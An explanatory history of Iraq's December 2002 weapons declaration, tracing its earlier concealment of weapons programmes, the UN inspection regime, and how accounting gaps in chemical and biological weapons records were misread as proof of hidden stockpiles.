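# Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration and the mistaken judgment that it was false

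## Iraq's weapons, the inspectors and the duty to declare

On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave United Nations weapons inspectors an 11,807-page declaration in which it said it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain called the declaration deceptive and invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of such weapons, so the declaration was true on its central point.

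Iraq's past conduct contributed to their disbelief. It had once held large stocks of chemical weapons and a smaller number of biological ones, and it had worked in secret on a nuclear bomb. Between 1991 and 1998, Iraqi officials gave the UN a series of supposedly complete accounts of these programmes, several of which were untrue.

### What Iraq had built by 1991

Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, attacked Iran in September 1980 and fought it for eight years. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the war convinced him that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry and that missile attacks on Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. His son-in-law, General Hussein Kamil, took charge of military industry in 1987. Kamil oversaw production of the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX, and his engineers rebuilt Soviet Scud missiles to fly further. Iraq fired missiles of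 this type at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the Gulf War of 1991. One of them killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, as the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, notes in its collection on Iraq.

The nuclear programme was older and better hidden. After Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor complex on 7 June 1981, Saddam put more money into the work and hid it. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a scholarly study based partly on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, Iraqi scientists then tried several methods of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. In January 1986 they managed to separate isotopes with electromagnets. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamil ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months, but the war ended it. Two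 historians cited in the study think that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

American officials and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear facilities around the world, learned the extent of this work only after the war, even though the agency had safeguards on Iraq's declared reactors throughout. Mohamed ElBaradei, later its director general, compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

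Iraq's biological weapons programme came last. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by the inspection body that the UN set up in 1999, describes it as much smaller than the chemical and missile programmes and the most covert of all. It still produced usable weapons, and by 1990 Iraq had biological warheads for its Scuds. In a recorded meeting in November 1995, the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that Iraq had also made 200 bombs.

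### What resolution 687 required

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire on 3 April in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the factories and laboratories used to develop and produce them. It also had to hand over any material usable in a nuclear weapon and agree not to acquire or develop such weapons.

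The process began with a declaration by Iraq, which had to state the locations, amounts and types of everything on the list within fifteen days. The Council assigned the checking of chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles to a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, and the checking of the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Their inspectors were to start from the sites that Iraq declared. They would have to find anything Iraq left out themselves, and UNSCOM could designate other sites to inspect.

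Iraq had a strong interest in completing this process quickly. The UN had banned nearly all trade with it since August 1990, and under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April 1991.

### Partial declarations and secret destruction

The first declaration arrived on 18 April. According to a UN chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and said that it had no biological weapons programme. It did not mention its effort to build a nuclear weapon. Kamil had told the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*.

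The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, reproduces a UN comparison of the weapons Iraq declared with those it retained. According to the comparison, Iraq had held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

The inspectors were harder to fool than Iraqi leaders had expected. In late June 1991 a joint UNSCOM and IAEA team tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that Iraq had used to enrich uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air, but UN officials later seized the equipment and had it destroyed. In September IAEA inspectors found a large collection of documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraqi officials refused to let the team leave with the documents, and the inspectors spent four days in the site's car park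 until the Security Council threatened enforcement.

The Iraq Survey Group found that in July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of the undeclared weapons in secret, which became known as the unilateral destruction. No inspectors watched it, and Iraq kept few usable records. The CIA concluded in a 2004 review that Iraq had also got rid of papers that could later have confirmed what it had done. Iraq also concealed its work at Rashdiya, the laboratory where it had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium. Workers stripped the building down, removed the topsoil and put up a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

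The unilateral destruction was real disarmament, but it violated resolution 687, which allowed destruction only under international supervision. It also deprived Iraq of its best means of proving that the weapons were gone. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, later judged the decision comparable to the invasion of Kuwait in the harm it did to the country. Iraqi leaders had mixed motives for the destruction, including the wish to end sanctions without admitting how much they had built.

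On 19 March 1992 Iraq admitted to the inspectors that it had possessed 89 more missiles and additional chemical weapons, and said it had destroyed most of these eight months earlier, in the summer of 1991. Its April 1991 declaration had therefore omitted more missiles than it listed.

By then the Security Council had raised its demands in resolution 707, of 15 August 1991, which called for "full, final and complete" disclosure of all the banned programmes. Iraq's later submissions took their name from that phrase. The first ones, in May and June 1992, covered biological weapons, missiles and chemical weapons. They were partly deceptive, but Iraq also handed over a great deal, and between July 1992 and June 1994 UNSCOM destroyed large quantities of chemical agents, their ingredients and the equipment for making them.

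### The biological programme, denied until 1995

Iraq's worst record was on biological weapons. Its account changed repeatedly over six years, as the dated entries in the United Nations chronology make plain:

| Date | Iraq's account of its biological programme |
|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | No biological weapons programme |
| 2 August 1991 | Research "for defensive military purposes" |
| May 1992 | First full disclosure: a "defensive" programme only |
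| March 1995 | Second full disclosure, still with no admission of an offensive programme |
| 1 July 1995 | An offensive programme, but no agent ever put into weapons |
| August 1995 | Third full disclosure, soon withdrawn; Iraq then admits a far larger programme, including filled weapons |
| June 1996 | Fourth full disclosure |
| September 1997 | Fifth full disclosure; an international panel unanimously finds it incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed |

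The admission of July 1995 came only after UNSCOM had assembled evidence that Iraq could not refute. At a meeting with Saddam that May, Aziz favoured admitting to a past programme, because the gap in Iraq's account was embarrassing the French and Russian governments, which wanted to ease sanctions. Kamil advised against revealing that Iraq had turned its agents into weapons, and the July declaration left this out, as he had advised.

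By this time the inspectors were fairly satisfied with the other fields. A UN article of 1995, *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, summarises UNSCOM's report of 20 June. The commission believed that it understood the extent of the past missile and chemical programmes and that the essential parts of both were gone. It did not see a pattern of concealment in the remaining uncertainties, though that confidence was much harder to maintain seven weeks later.

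### Kamil's defection

Around 8 August 1995 (accounts differ by a day either way), Kamil fled to Jordan with his brother and their families. He had run all of Iraq's weapons programmes, and officials in Baghdad did not know how much he would tell. To pre-empt him, Iraq withdrew the biological disclosure it had just submitted, and on 17 August, according to the Washington Institute, an American policy institute, it admitted producing biological weapons.

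Iraq also released a mass of hidden papers, in a way that damaged its credibility. Since 1991 Iraqi security units had been moving the weapons programmes' technical documents between safe houses. The Iraq Survey Group found that after Kamil fled, one unit spent nearly two days burning them and destroyed about a quarter. New orders then came to truck the rest by night to a chicken farm that Kamil owned, so that he would take the blame. An Iraqi official telephoned Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, about an hour before Ekéus was due to leave Baghdad, and urged him to visit the farm. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed. But the papers were genuine, and they led to further Iraqi disclosures about VX and the design of a nuclear weapon.

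Ekéus went on to Amman and interviewed Kamil on the evening of 22 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the inspectors' notes of the conversation, records that Kamil confirmed Iraq had filled bombs and about 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and had concealed sites as a deliberate strategy. But Kamil also told them, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said Iraq still had the means to start again, including blueprints, computer disks and two Scud launchers that one of Saddam's guard units was hiding.

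Kamil was a flawed witness. He spoke through an interpreter and could not remember many details. When the inspectors asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons before or after their arrival, he gave both answers within a few sentences. Still, he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, and as an opponent of the government he had little to gain by clearing it. The searches after 2003 confirmed his main statement. Kamil had returned to Iraq in February 1996, apparently with a promise of pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

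The CIA's 2004 review concluded that Iraq had released the papers in a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean, and that major concealment ended in 1995. The inspectors at the time saw it very differently, because they had just learned that Iraq had misled them for four years about an arsenal of biological weapons. UNSCOM now turned to searching for documents and for the people who had organised the concealment.

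Iraq gave the inspectors new grounds for suspicion. In November 1995 the Jordanian government intercepted a shipment of missile guidance components on its way to Iraq. Iraq denied having tried to buy them, but UNSCOM found that Iraqi officials had taken part in the purchase. More such parts were found in the Tigris river. Iraq also denied having used certain equipment to make VX, and admitted this only in May 1997. That September, inspectors waiting to enter a site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a nearby river.

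### The inspectors leave, and four years without them

UNSCOM's search for the concealment network took it to military bases, security offices and eventually the presidential palaces, which Iraq declared off limits. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, negotiated special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites in February 1998, and inspectors finished their first visits in April. On 5 August Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with UNSCOM and the IAEA, because Saddam and his advisers had come to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. On 31 October it also suspended work with the UN's monitoring teams. Under threat of attack, it agreed on 14 November to cooperate again, but then went back on that decision.

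Iraq obstructed the inspectors until they could not work. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, before American and British forces began several days of air strikes, Operation Desert Fox. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. Strictly speaking, Iraq did not expel them, though later accounts often say it did, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* itself uses the phrase "kicked out".

When the inspectors left, they had largely disarmed Iraq. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group that drew mainly on the inspectors' final reports, the UN teams had destroyed more than 38,500 filled and empty chemical munitions and all of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant. The IAEA later stated that no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved in December 1998. It was a little more guarded in its February 1999 report, since Iraq had never documented when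 and how it abandoned the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had a longer list of open questions, chiefly about weapons and materials whose fate Iraq could not document.

Work on those questions now stopped, because no inspectors were in the country to interview witnesses, dig at disposal sites or test Iraqi explanations. The monitoring system, which had included remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands, stopped too, so there was now also doubt about what Iraq had done since. In December 1999 the Security Council created UNMOVIC to replace UNSCOM, but Iraq would not admit it. Outside governments had to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and the accounts of exiles, which could look much the same whether or not Iraq was rearming. In September 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a study that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling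 chemical weapons.

### Resolution 1441

On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush called on the UN to enforce its resolutions on Iraq and implied that the United States would act if the UN did not. Four days later Iraq offered to readmit inspectors "without conditions". The White House responded with a timeline of occasions since 1991 when Iraq had accepted inspections and then obstructed them.

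The Security Council unanimously passed its new demands on 8 November in *Resolution 1441* (2002). It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". In the Council's usage, a material breach is a violation serious enough to put the 1991 ceasefire in question. In January 1993, after Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, the Council's president had called the ban a material breach and warned of "serious consequences", a phrase that resolution 1441 repeats. Later that month, French, British and American forces bombed sites in southern Iraq.

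Paragraph 3 required Iraq to give UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the Council, within 30 days, a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration of all aspects of its programmes" for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and other means of delivery, such as unmanned aircraft. Iraq had to state any holdings of weapons, agents and components and their precise locations, and describe the work of its research and production facilities. It also had to declare chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that it said were unrelated to weapons, which included a good deal of ordinary industry and science.

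A truthful statement that Iraq had no weapons would meet only part of this requirement. The Council had opened the resolution by deploring Iraq's past failure to give a complete disclosure, and it expected one now. *Disarming Saddam*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of the crisis, says the new declaration was supposed to cover banned activity since 1998 and settle the questions Iraq had left unanswered when the inspectors departed. Those questions concerned weapons Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991, largely without records.

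In paragraph 4, the Council decided that "false statements or omissions in the declarations" and "failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully in" carrying out the resolution "shall constitute a further material breach". Because "and" joined the two clauses, governments would later disagree over whether a bad declaration was enough on its own. Any breach would be reported to the Council, which undertook to meet at once and consider the situation. In paragraph 13, the Council recalled that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

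Iraq accepted the resolution on 13 November. Inspectors began work on 27 November, almost four years after the previous inspectors had left. Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December, a day before the deadline.

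## How weapons came to be counted as unaccounted for

Most of the questions the Security Council wanted Iraq to settle came from a form of bookkeeping called a material balance. Inspectors start with the amount of a weapon or chemical that a country made or imported. They subtract what it used, what it lost and what it can prove it destroyed. Anything left over is "unaccounted for".

UNSCOM explained the method in its last full report, which the Council circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Iraq alone was responsible for supplying evidence of both the weapons it had once held and the weapons it no longer had. Inspectors subtracted the second amount from the first. They would subtract a tonne of nerve agent if they watched Iraqi soldiers blow it up, but not if the soldiers had done so in secret and kept no records. The remainder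 therefore measures missing evidence. Some of the weapons in it may still exist, but the calculation cannot show how many.

### Why the remainder is so uncertain

A hypothetical country that made 3,000 tonnes of a chemical agent, fired 2,500 tonnes in a war and destroyed 450 tonnes afterwards would have 50 tonnes unaccounted for.

None of these figures is exact. Suppose the production figure could be wrong by 5 per cent (150 tonnes), the wartime figure by 10 per cent (250 tonnes) and the destruction figure by 5 per cent (22.5 tonnes). If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

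√(150² + 250² + 22.5²) ≈ 290 tonnes

The remainder is then 50 tonnes, give or take 290. The country might have as much as 340 tonnes hidden, or it might have none. More work at the destruction sites would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the production and wartime records. Even a perfect count of the 450 tonnes destroyed would leave it at about 290 tonnes.

Iraq's real figures showed much the same pattern. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives Iraq's totals for mustard, an oily liquid that burns the skin and lungs. Iraq said it had made 2,850 tonnes, used 2,070 and thrown away 100, and UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 596. That leaves 84 tonnes unaccounted for. For sarin and a closely related agent, Iraq declared 795 tonnes made, but the amounts used, lost to bombing and destroyed add up to 812, which is 17 tonnes more than it said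 it had made. UNMOVIC put this down to rough figures, since Iraq had estimated the amount in its weapons from average loads. The same error in the other direction would probably have been counted as missing agent.

A balance can also miss weapons that do exist. UNSCOM warned that its tables often started from Iraq's declared totals, which it had not verified. If Iraq had hidden part of its production, the figures could still balance.

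The method worked best for missiles. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM the delivery data and engine serial numbers. The inspectors accounted for 817 of them, partly by digging up engines from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret. The method worked less well for anthrax, which had no serial numbers for a foreign government to supply.

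### What the inspectors left open in 1999

Iraq declared that it had held 127,941 chemical and biological munitions in January 1991, of which about 28,600 were filled. *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, an annex to UNSCOM's report, listed about 650 filled munitions as unaccounted for: 550 artillery shells and roughly 100 biological bombs. UNSCOM also had doubts about some 18,000 empty munitions. It did not attempt a balance for biological weapons as a whole because it had "no firm basis for either side" of the balance.

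The Security Council asked a second group, a panel that included UNSCOM and IAEA experts, to review the evidence. Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, chaired it. The panel's report, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999), found that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. It listed much the same open questions as UNSCOM, but noted that the search for answers might be reaching diminishing returns. It said that some uncertainty was inevitable in trying to prove that a whole country had no easily hidden objects, and that how much to accept was "a policy judgement". The members disagreed about how much the remaining gaps mattered, and Amorim said in remarks published by the United Nations (1999) that they had not tried to reach agreed conclusions on this.

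UNSCOM took a harder line, writing that if Iraq could not settle the main issues, this would "point to more ominous explanations" for the other gaps. In August 1998 Iraq had demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because, it said, Iraq controlled the most important information and could easily mislead inspectors who had to prove their case. Given Iraq's record, the objection was sound, but it also meant that Iraq might never be able to explain a gap if the evidence really was gone.

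The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wrote in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002) that most issues were open because Iraq's account lacked support, and only a few because something contradicted it. Blix still thought the inspectors had been right to list these issues, and Britain's official Iraq Inquiry quotes him as calling them "professionally justified".

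### Growth media and anthrax

The best-known item on the list began as bags and drums of bacterial food. To make a biological agent, technicians grow bacteria in tanks called fermenters, using nutrients known as growth media. Iraq imported over 40 tonnes of these in 1988. UNSCOM compared the imports it knew of with the amounts that Iraq said it had used or lost and the amounts that inspectors had destroyed. It arrived at these minimum shortfalls:

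| Growth medium | Unaccounted for | Agent it could have made, by UNSCOM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast extract | 520 kg | 26,000 litres of anthrax spores |
| Peptone | 1,100 kg | 5,500 litres of the bacterium that causes gas gangrene |
| Casein | 460 kg | 1,200 litres of botulinum toxin, a paralysing poison |
| Thioglycollate broth | 80 kg | No separate estimate |
| Total | 2,160 kg | |

American officials later quoted the total of 2,160 kg of growth media alongside a figure of 26,000 litres of anthrax, about three times the 8,445 litres Iraq had declared. The anthrax figure relates only to the yeast extract, which made up less than a quarter of the total.

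The shortfall in yeast extract, 520 kg or about 7 per cent of what Iraq said it had acquired, was a rough estimate. Iraq had opened most of the containers before UNSCOM supervised their destruction in 1996, and many had wrong or duplicate labels. Inspectors had also confirmed that Iraq burned and buried growth media beside its Al-Hakam plant in 1991, but could not tell how much. UNSCOM thought the true shortfall was probably much larger, because it had estimated generously what the opened and badly labelled containers held. It also believed that Iraq had invented the theft of about 700 kg of peptone to make its accounts balance.

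UNSCOM calculated the figure of 26,000 litres of anthrax by assuming that each of the 520 kg of missing yeast extract could yield 50 litres. Iraq could have made that much only if all the missing extract existed and was used for anthrax, enough fermenters were free, and no batches failed. UNSCOM presented the figure as a measure of what was possible.

By March 2003 UNMOVIC had found that the overall account for growth media balanced to within a few per cent. It saw no point in asking Iraq more about yeast extract, because the answers were unlikely to make the figures more precise. Yet UNMOVIC also stated a "strong presumption" that Iraq had failed to destroy about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which might still exist. Its argument relied much less on the balance. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any, and UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq could have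 produced 7,000 extra litres there and at Al-Hakam in early January 1991. It also had unpublished information that Iraq had moved bulk anthrax away from Al-Hakam during the war. UNMOVIC doubted that Iraqi officials would have brought the anthrax back in July 1991, when inspectors might arrive at any time. This doubt was only a guess, though a reasonable one, about what a careful government would do.

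### Shells, bombs and nerve agent

The 550 mustard shells worried inspectors because they might still work. Iraq said it had lost them shortly after the Gulf War, and the inspectors never found them. They were a small part of the roughly 70,000 such shells that Iraq had filled. Iraq presented 13,000 shells for destruction, of which UNSCOM counted 12,792, and UNSCOM blamed discrepancies of this kind on the difficulty of counting large piles. Treating the missing 550 as a hidden stock meant assuming that Iraq's figure for them was an exact count, but in March 2003 Iraqi investigators told UNMOVIC that it came from approximations.

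Iraq's account of its biological bombs was much weaker. It first said it had filled 166 R-400 bombs. It then produced a diary recording the destruction of 157 R-400s and lowered its total to match, cutting the number filled with one agent from 16 to 7. The diary did not record what the bombs contained. By 1998 UNSCOM had found the remains of up to 60. Photographs also showed R-400s with biological markings at an undeclared airfield in October 1991, by which time Iraq claimed to have destroyed them all. The inspectors therefore knew that part of Iraq's account was false. The conclusion that Iraq still had about 100 filled bombs was an inference, based on the assumption that the bombs missing from the destruction site had survived elsewhere.

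Estimates of Iraq's VX, a nerve agent that can kill through the skin, varied widely. Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes, including 1.5 tonnes in 1990 that it said it had poured onto the ground. Soil samples contained a breakdown product of VX, but the inspectors could not work out the quantity. In February 1998, experts convened by UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had been capable of making perhaps 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991, of uncertain quality. The Washington Institute calculated that Iraq's 600 tons of VX ingredients would make 200 tons of the agent.

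That calculation assumed that the ingredients had survived. UNSCOM's tables show 654 tonnes of three VX ingredients left over from production, but inspectors had seen evidence that most of this had been destroyed, either in the 1991 bombing or by Iraq itself. They could usually confirm that a chemical had been present, but not how much of it. Iraq would also have needed a working plant to make VX, and the Gulf War had wrecked the ones it had used. Even so, UNMOVIC had good reason to keep the question open. Iraq had lied about the programme, had almost no records for 1990 and could not explain why some laboratory tests had found VX residue on destroyed warheads.

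The largest number on the list referred mostly to empty munitions. The Washington Institute counted 30,000 to 40,000 munitions that Iraq could fill with chemical or biological agents, including 15,000 artillery shells and at least 15,000 rockets. The shells were probably the 15,616 empty ones that Iraq said it had converted to ordinary explosive rounds. UNSCOM examined 1,779 of these and was satisfied. Iraq said it had melted down 15,000 empty rockets and showed the inspectors blocks of metal, but they could not match the blocks to particular weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions, mainly because Iraq had destroyed munitions unilaterally. Counting them as a chemical arsenal required assuming that they still existed and that Iraq had chemical agents to fill them.

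### The Air Force document

In July 1998 an UNSCOM inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a record of the chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it from the inspector and refused to return it. According to the record, the air force had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared.

Missing records alone can create a gap like this. For example, an air force might own 100 bombs and drop 80, leaving 20. If an airbase that dropped 20 of them loses its files, an officer who adds up the surviving records years later will count only 60 dropped. Anyone who subtracts 60 from 100 will conclude that 40 bombs remain, 20 more than exist.

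Iraq gave essentially this explanation after it handed the document to UNMOVIC in late 2002. It said that an officer had compiled the figures in 1995, seven years after the war, without the records of three airbases, which had been lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. UNMOVIC put the gap at 6,526 bombs, about a fifth of the bombs Iraq had made or bought for chemical and biological use. The missing bombs would have held around 1,000 tonnes of agent, more than twice the amount that Iraq admitted having in bulk storage in January 1991.

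Blix told the Security Council on 19 December that the document might help to resolve the accounting for Iraq's chemical weapons, but that it was too early to say whether it supported Iraq's account. UNMOVIC was still reviewing Iraq's explanation the following March, and wanted to know the officer's name and whereabouts. The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious of a paper that Iraq had seized from them, but anyone who inferred from it that Iraq had hidden 6,526 bombs had to assume that the officer's list was complete.

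### Which agents could have lasted until 2002

Any stock left over from 1990 would have been twelve years old. Mustard keeps well, and Iraq was wrong to claim that the contents of the 550 shells had long since degraded. UNSCOM recovered a dozen mustard shells in 1997 and 1998 and found the agent still 94 to 97 per cent pure. UNMOVIC later confirmed that such shells remained potent after twelve years. Mustard bombs had lasted less well, and Iraqi documents described many leaks.

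Iraq's sarin averaged less than 60 per cent purity when new and fell below 40 per cent, Iraq's own minimum, within three to twelve months. UNMOVIC thought that any sarin left in old rockets was unlikely to work. The VX that Iraq was known to have made in quantity had to be used within one to eight weeks. Iraqi chemists had also found a slower method that produced purer VX, which could have lasted if they had learned to stabilise it. UNMOVIC doubted that they had made much VX this way before the Gulf War.

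Experts disagreed about how long Iraq's anthrax would last. Anthony Cordesman, an American military analyst, argued in 1998 that Iraq seemed to have only wet anthrax, which had a fairly limited life. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, judged in September 2002 that wet anthrax from 1989 or 1990 would still be infectious if Iraq had stored it properly. UNMOVIC agreed with the institute. Dried anthrax would last indefinitely, but UNMOVIC had no evidence that Iraq had ever dried it in bulk. Experts disagreed less about botulinum toxin, which the institute considered useless by 2002.

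### From "unaccounted for" to "has"

A missing drum of yeast extract from 1990 could be a usable weapon in 2002 only if four things were true. The drum had to be real and not a bookkeeping error. Iraq had to have used the extract to grow anthrax, kept the anthrax, and stored it well enough to keep it alive. Public statements often left these conditions out. If, for illustration, each were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent.

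The change in wording began within days of UNSCOM's report. According to *Iraq has 1.5 tonnes nerve gas* (1999), a news summary on the India Environment Portal, *Newsweek* said UNSCOM had reported that Iraq "has" chemical weapons, including 550 mustard shells and 1.5 tonnes of VX. UNSCOM had reported only that it could not confirm what had happened to these weapons.

Briefings for officials could blur the difference too. *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, carefully described most items as ones that Iraq "has not accounted for and may still possess". These included 45 missile warheads, apparently the same 45 that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. By June 1998 UNSCOM had dug up the remains of at least 43 of those. The briefing was less careful about VX, stating that UNSCOM believed Iraq had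 manufactured over 200 tons. UNSCOM's experts, however, had spoken of what Iraq was capable of making and had given a much lower figure.

In the autumn of 2002 the claims became stronger. UNSCOM had written that Iraq's anthrax production "could be at least 3 times greater than stated". On 12 September the US State Department said UNSCOM's experts had concluded that Iraq "actually produced two to four times the amount of most agents" it had declared. The British government's dossier of 24 September stayed closer to the source on this point, saying that inspectors had been "unable to account for" the growth media.

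On 7 October President Bush said that Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents, and that inspectors thought it had "likely" made two to four times as much. He called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". The 30,000 litres were a fair total of what Iraq had declared, but nearly two-thirds was botulinum toxin, and Iraq said it had used or destroyed the whole amount by 1991. By January 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, was asking for proof that Iraq had destroyed the tens of thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin "we know it had" before the inspectors left in 1998.

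Two days later Bush told Congress that the UN had concluded Iraq had enough material for more than 38,000 litres of botulinum toxin. UNSCOM had suggested in a report that Iraq might have made at least twice the 19,180 litres it declared, but elsewhere in that report it calculated that the missing casein was enough for only 1,200 litres. UNMOVIC concluded in March that Iraq was unlikely to have made significant undeclared quantities of the toxin, because it would have run out of growth media.

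## What the declaration said and how it was judged in December 2002

Iraq handed over its declaration at 8 p.m. on 7 December 2002 at the Canal Hotel in Baghdad, the inspectors' base in the country. It consisted of documents and CD-ROMs, according to a joint statement by UNMOVIC and the IAEA (IAEA, 2002). Major General Hussam Muhammad Amin, the head of Iraq's liaison with the inspectors, had been in charge of preparing it, The New York Times (2002) reported. Dawn's *UN gets Iraq arms dossier* quotes him as telling journalists that "Iraq is empty of any arms of mass destruction".

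The declaration's central claim was that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the inspectors left at the end of 1998 and had not designed, bought, made or stored any since.

### Why most Council members saw an edited copy

UNMOVIC officials took the chemical, biological and missile files to New York, and the IAEA took the nuclear files to Vienna, as Judy Aita reported in *Weapons Inspectors Begin Analysis of Iraqi Weapons Declaration*. UNMOVIC also brought a complete set to New York for the Security Council. The United States took the Council's set and gave copies to the other permanent members, Britain, France, Russia and China, according to The Vindicator's *Declaration includes nuke secrets of past*.

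The Security Council's ten elected members had to wait for an edited copy of the declaration. Iraq had described its old nuclear programme in such detail that parts of the text explained how to assemble a nuclear weapon, and the inspectors decided to remove those parts. The five permanent members, which all had nuclear weapons already, kept the full version, as Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration* notes. UNMOVIC and the IAEA each edited their own portion, and UN officials were ready to distribute the result on 17 December, according to Scoop's *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration*.

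The editing took time that the inspectors needed for analysis. When Blix briefed the Council on 19 December, he said that some members had received the working version only a day earlier. UNMOVIC had received the text a week before that version was ready, but its analysts had spent the week preparing the working version, so Blix called his own comments provisional.

### Old text and new admissions

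The declaration's main text ran to 11,807 pages in English, Arabic and Russian, at least 4,000 of them in Arabic. Iraq added CD-ROMs of monitoring reports covering the years without inspectors and a separate dossier of more than 300 pages on monitored sites. ZNetwork's *Misreporting Iraq's Weapons Declaration* gives page counts for every field except chemical weapons. Subtracting those counts from the total leaves about 1,800 pages for chemical weapons.

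Most of these pages were old. Blix traced the biological, chemical and missile parts to earlier Iraqi submissions. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which approved the government's agreed intelligence assessments, did the same for the nuclear part in *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002).

| Part | Pages | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 6,287 | Iraq's 1996 missile declaration, with updates |
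| Nuclear, to 1991 | 2,081 | Iraq's 1998 disclosure to the IAEA, with a new summary |
| Nuclear, since 1991 | 300 | New text in Arabic |
| Chemical | About 1,800 | Iraq's 1996 chemical declaration, with updates |
| Biological | 1,334 | Iraq's disclosure of September 1997 |

The biological part was the least suitable for reuse. Iraq resubmitted its 1997 disclosure, which an international panel had rejected, with the original typing errors. Blix acknowledged that nobody could compile some 10,000 pages in a month without using a lot of old material. Still, Iraq had known for almost four years which questions the inspectors wanted answered.

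The new material mostly concerned civilian industry and permitted missiles since 1998. Iraq described a new engine design, replacement guidance systems for anti-aircraft missiles and a short-range rocket made from 81 mm aluminium tubes. It listed 40 more biological sites that it said had no connection with weapons. It also gave a fuller account of what had happened to its chemical weapons ingredients. Blix thought this account might help the inspectors understand the subject, though it did not settle the matter. British defence analysts, apparently reading the same passage, thought Iraq had confused the issue further.

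Some of the new material was against Iraq's interest. Iraq disclosed that it had imported missile engines and raw material for solid missile fuel in violation of UN resolutions, and inspectors confirmed that some of the engines had arrived as late as 2002. It also disclosed that it had repaired chemical equipment destroyed under UNSCOM supervision and was using it to make chlorine at a civilian plant. It acknowledged using parts from an imported anti-aircraft missile in its Al Samoud missile, although UNSCOM had told it in 1994 and 1997 not to do this. A government that only wanted to deceive would have had little reason to include these items.

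Iraq also left out information it could easily have supplied. In February 1999 it had given the Amorim panel a table of additional imports of growth media. The new declaration omitted the table, and Blix asked for an explanation. Iraq also removed the names of people it had listed in earlier biological disclosures, but noted that UNMOVIC could have them on request. Blix had told Iraqi officials in November that he would ask for such names, so this omission had an innocent explanation.

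Iraq's later list of weapons personnel was harder to excuse. At the end of December it sent UNMOVIC the names of 117 people from the chemical programme, 120 from the biological and 156 from the missile programme. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, called the list inadequate because it omitted some people Iraq had named in its earlier declarations. He pointed out that a good list could have helped Iraq, because tracing former weapons scientists to ordinary jobs would have given inspectors some evidence that the programmes had ended.

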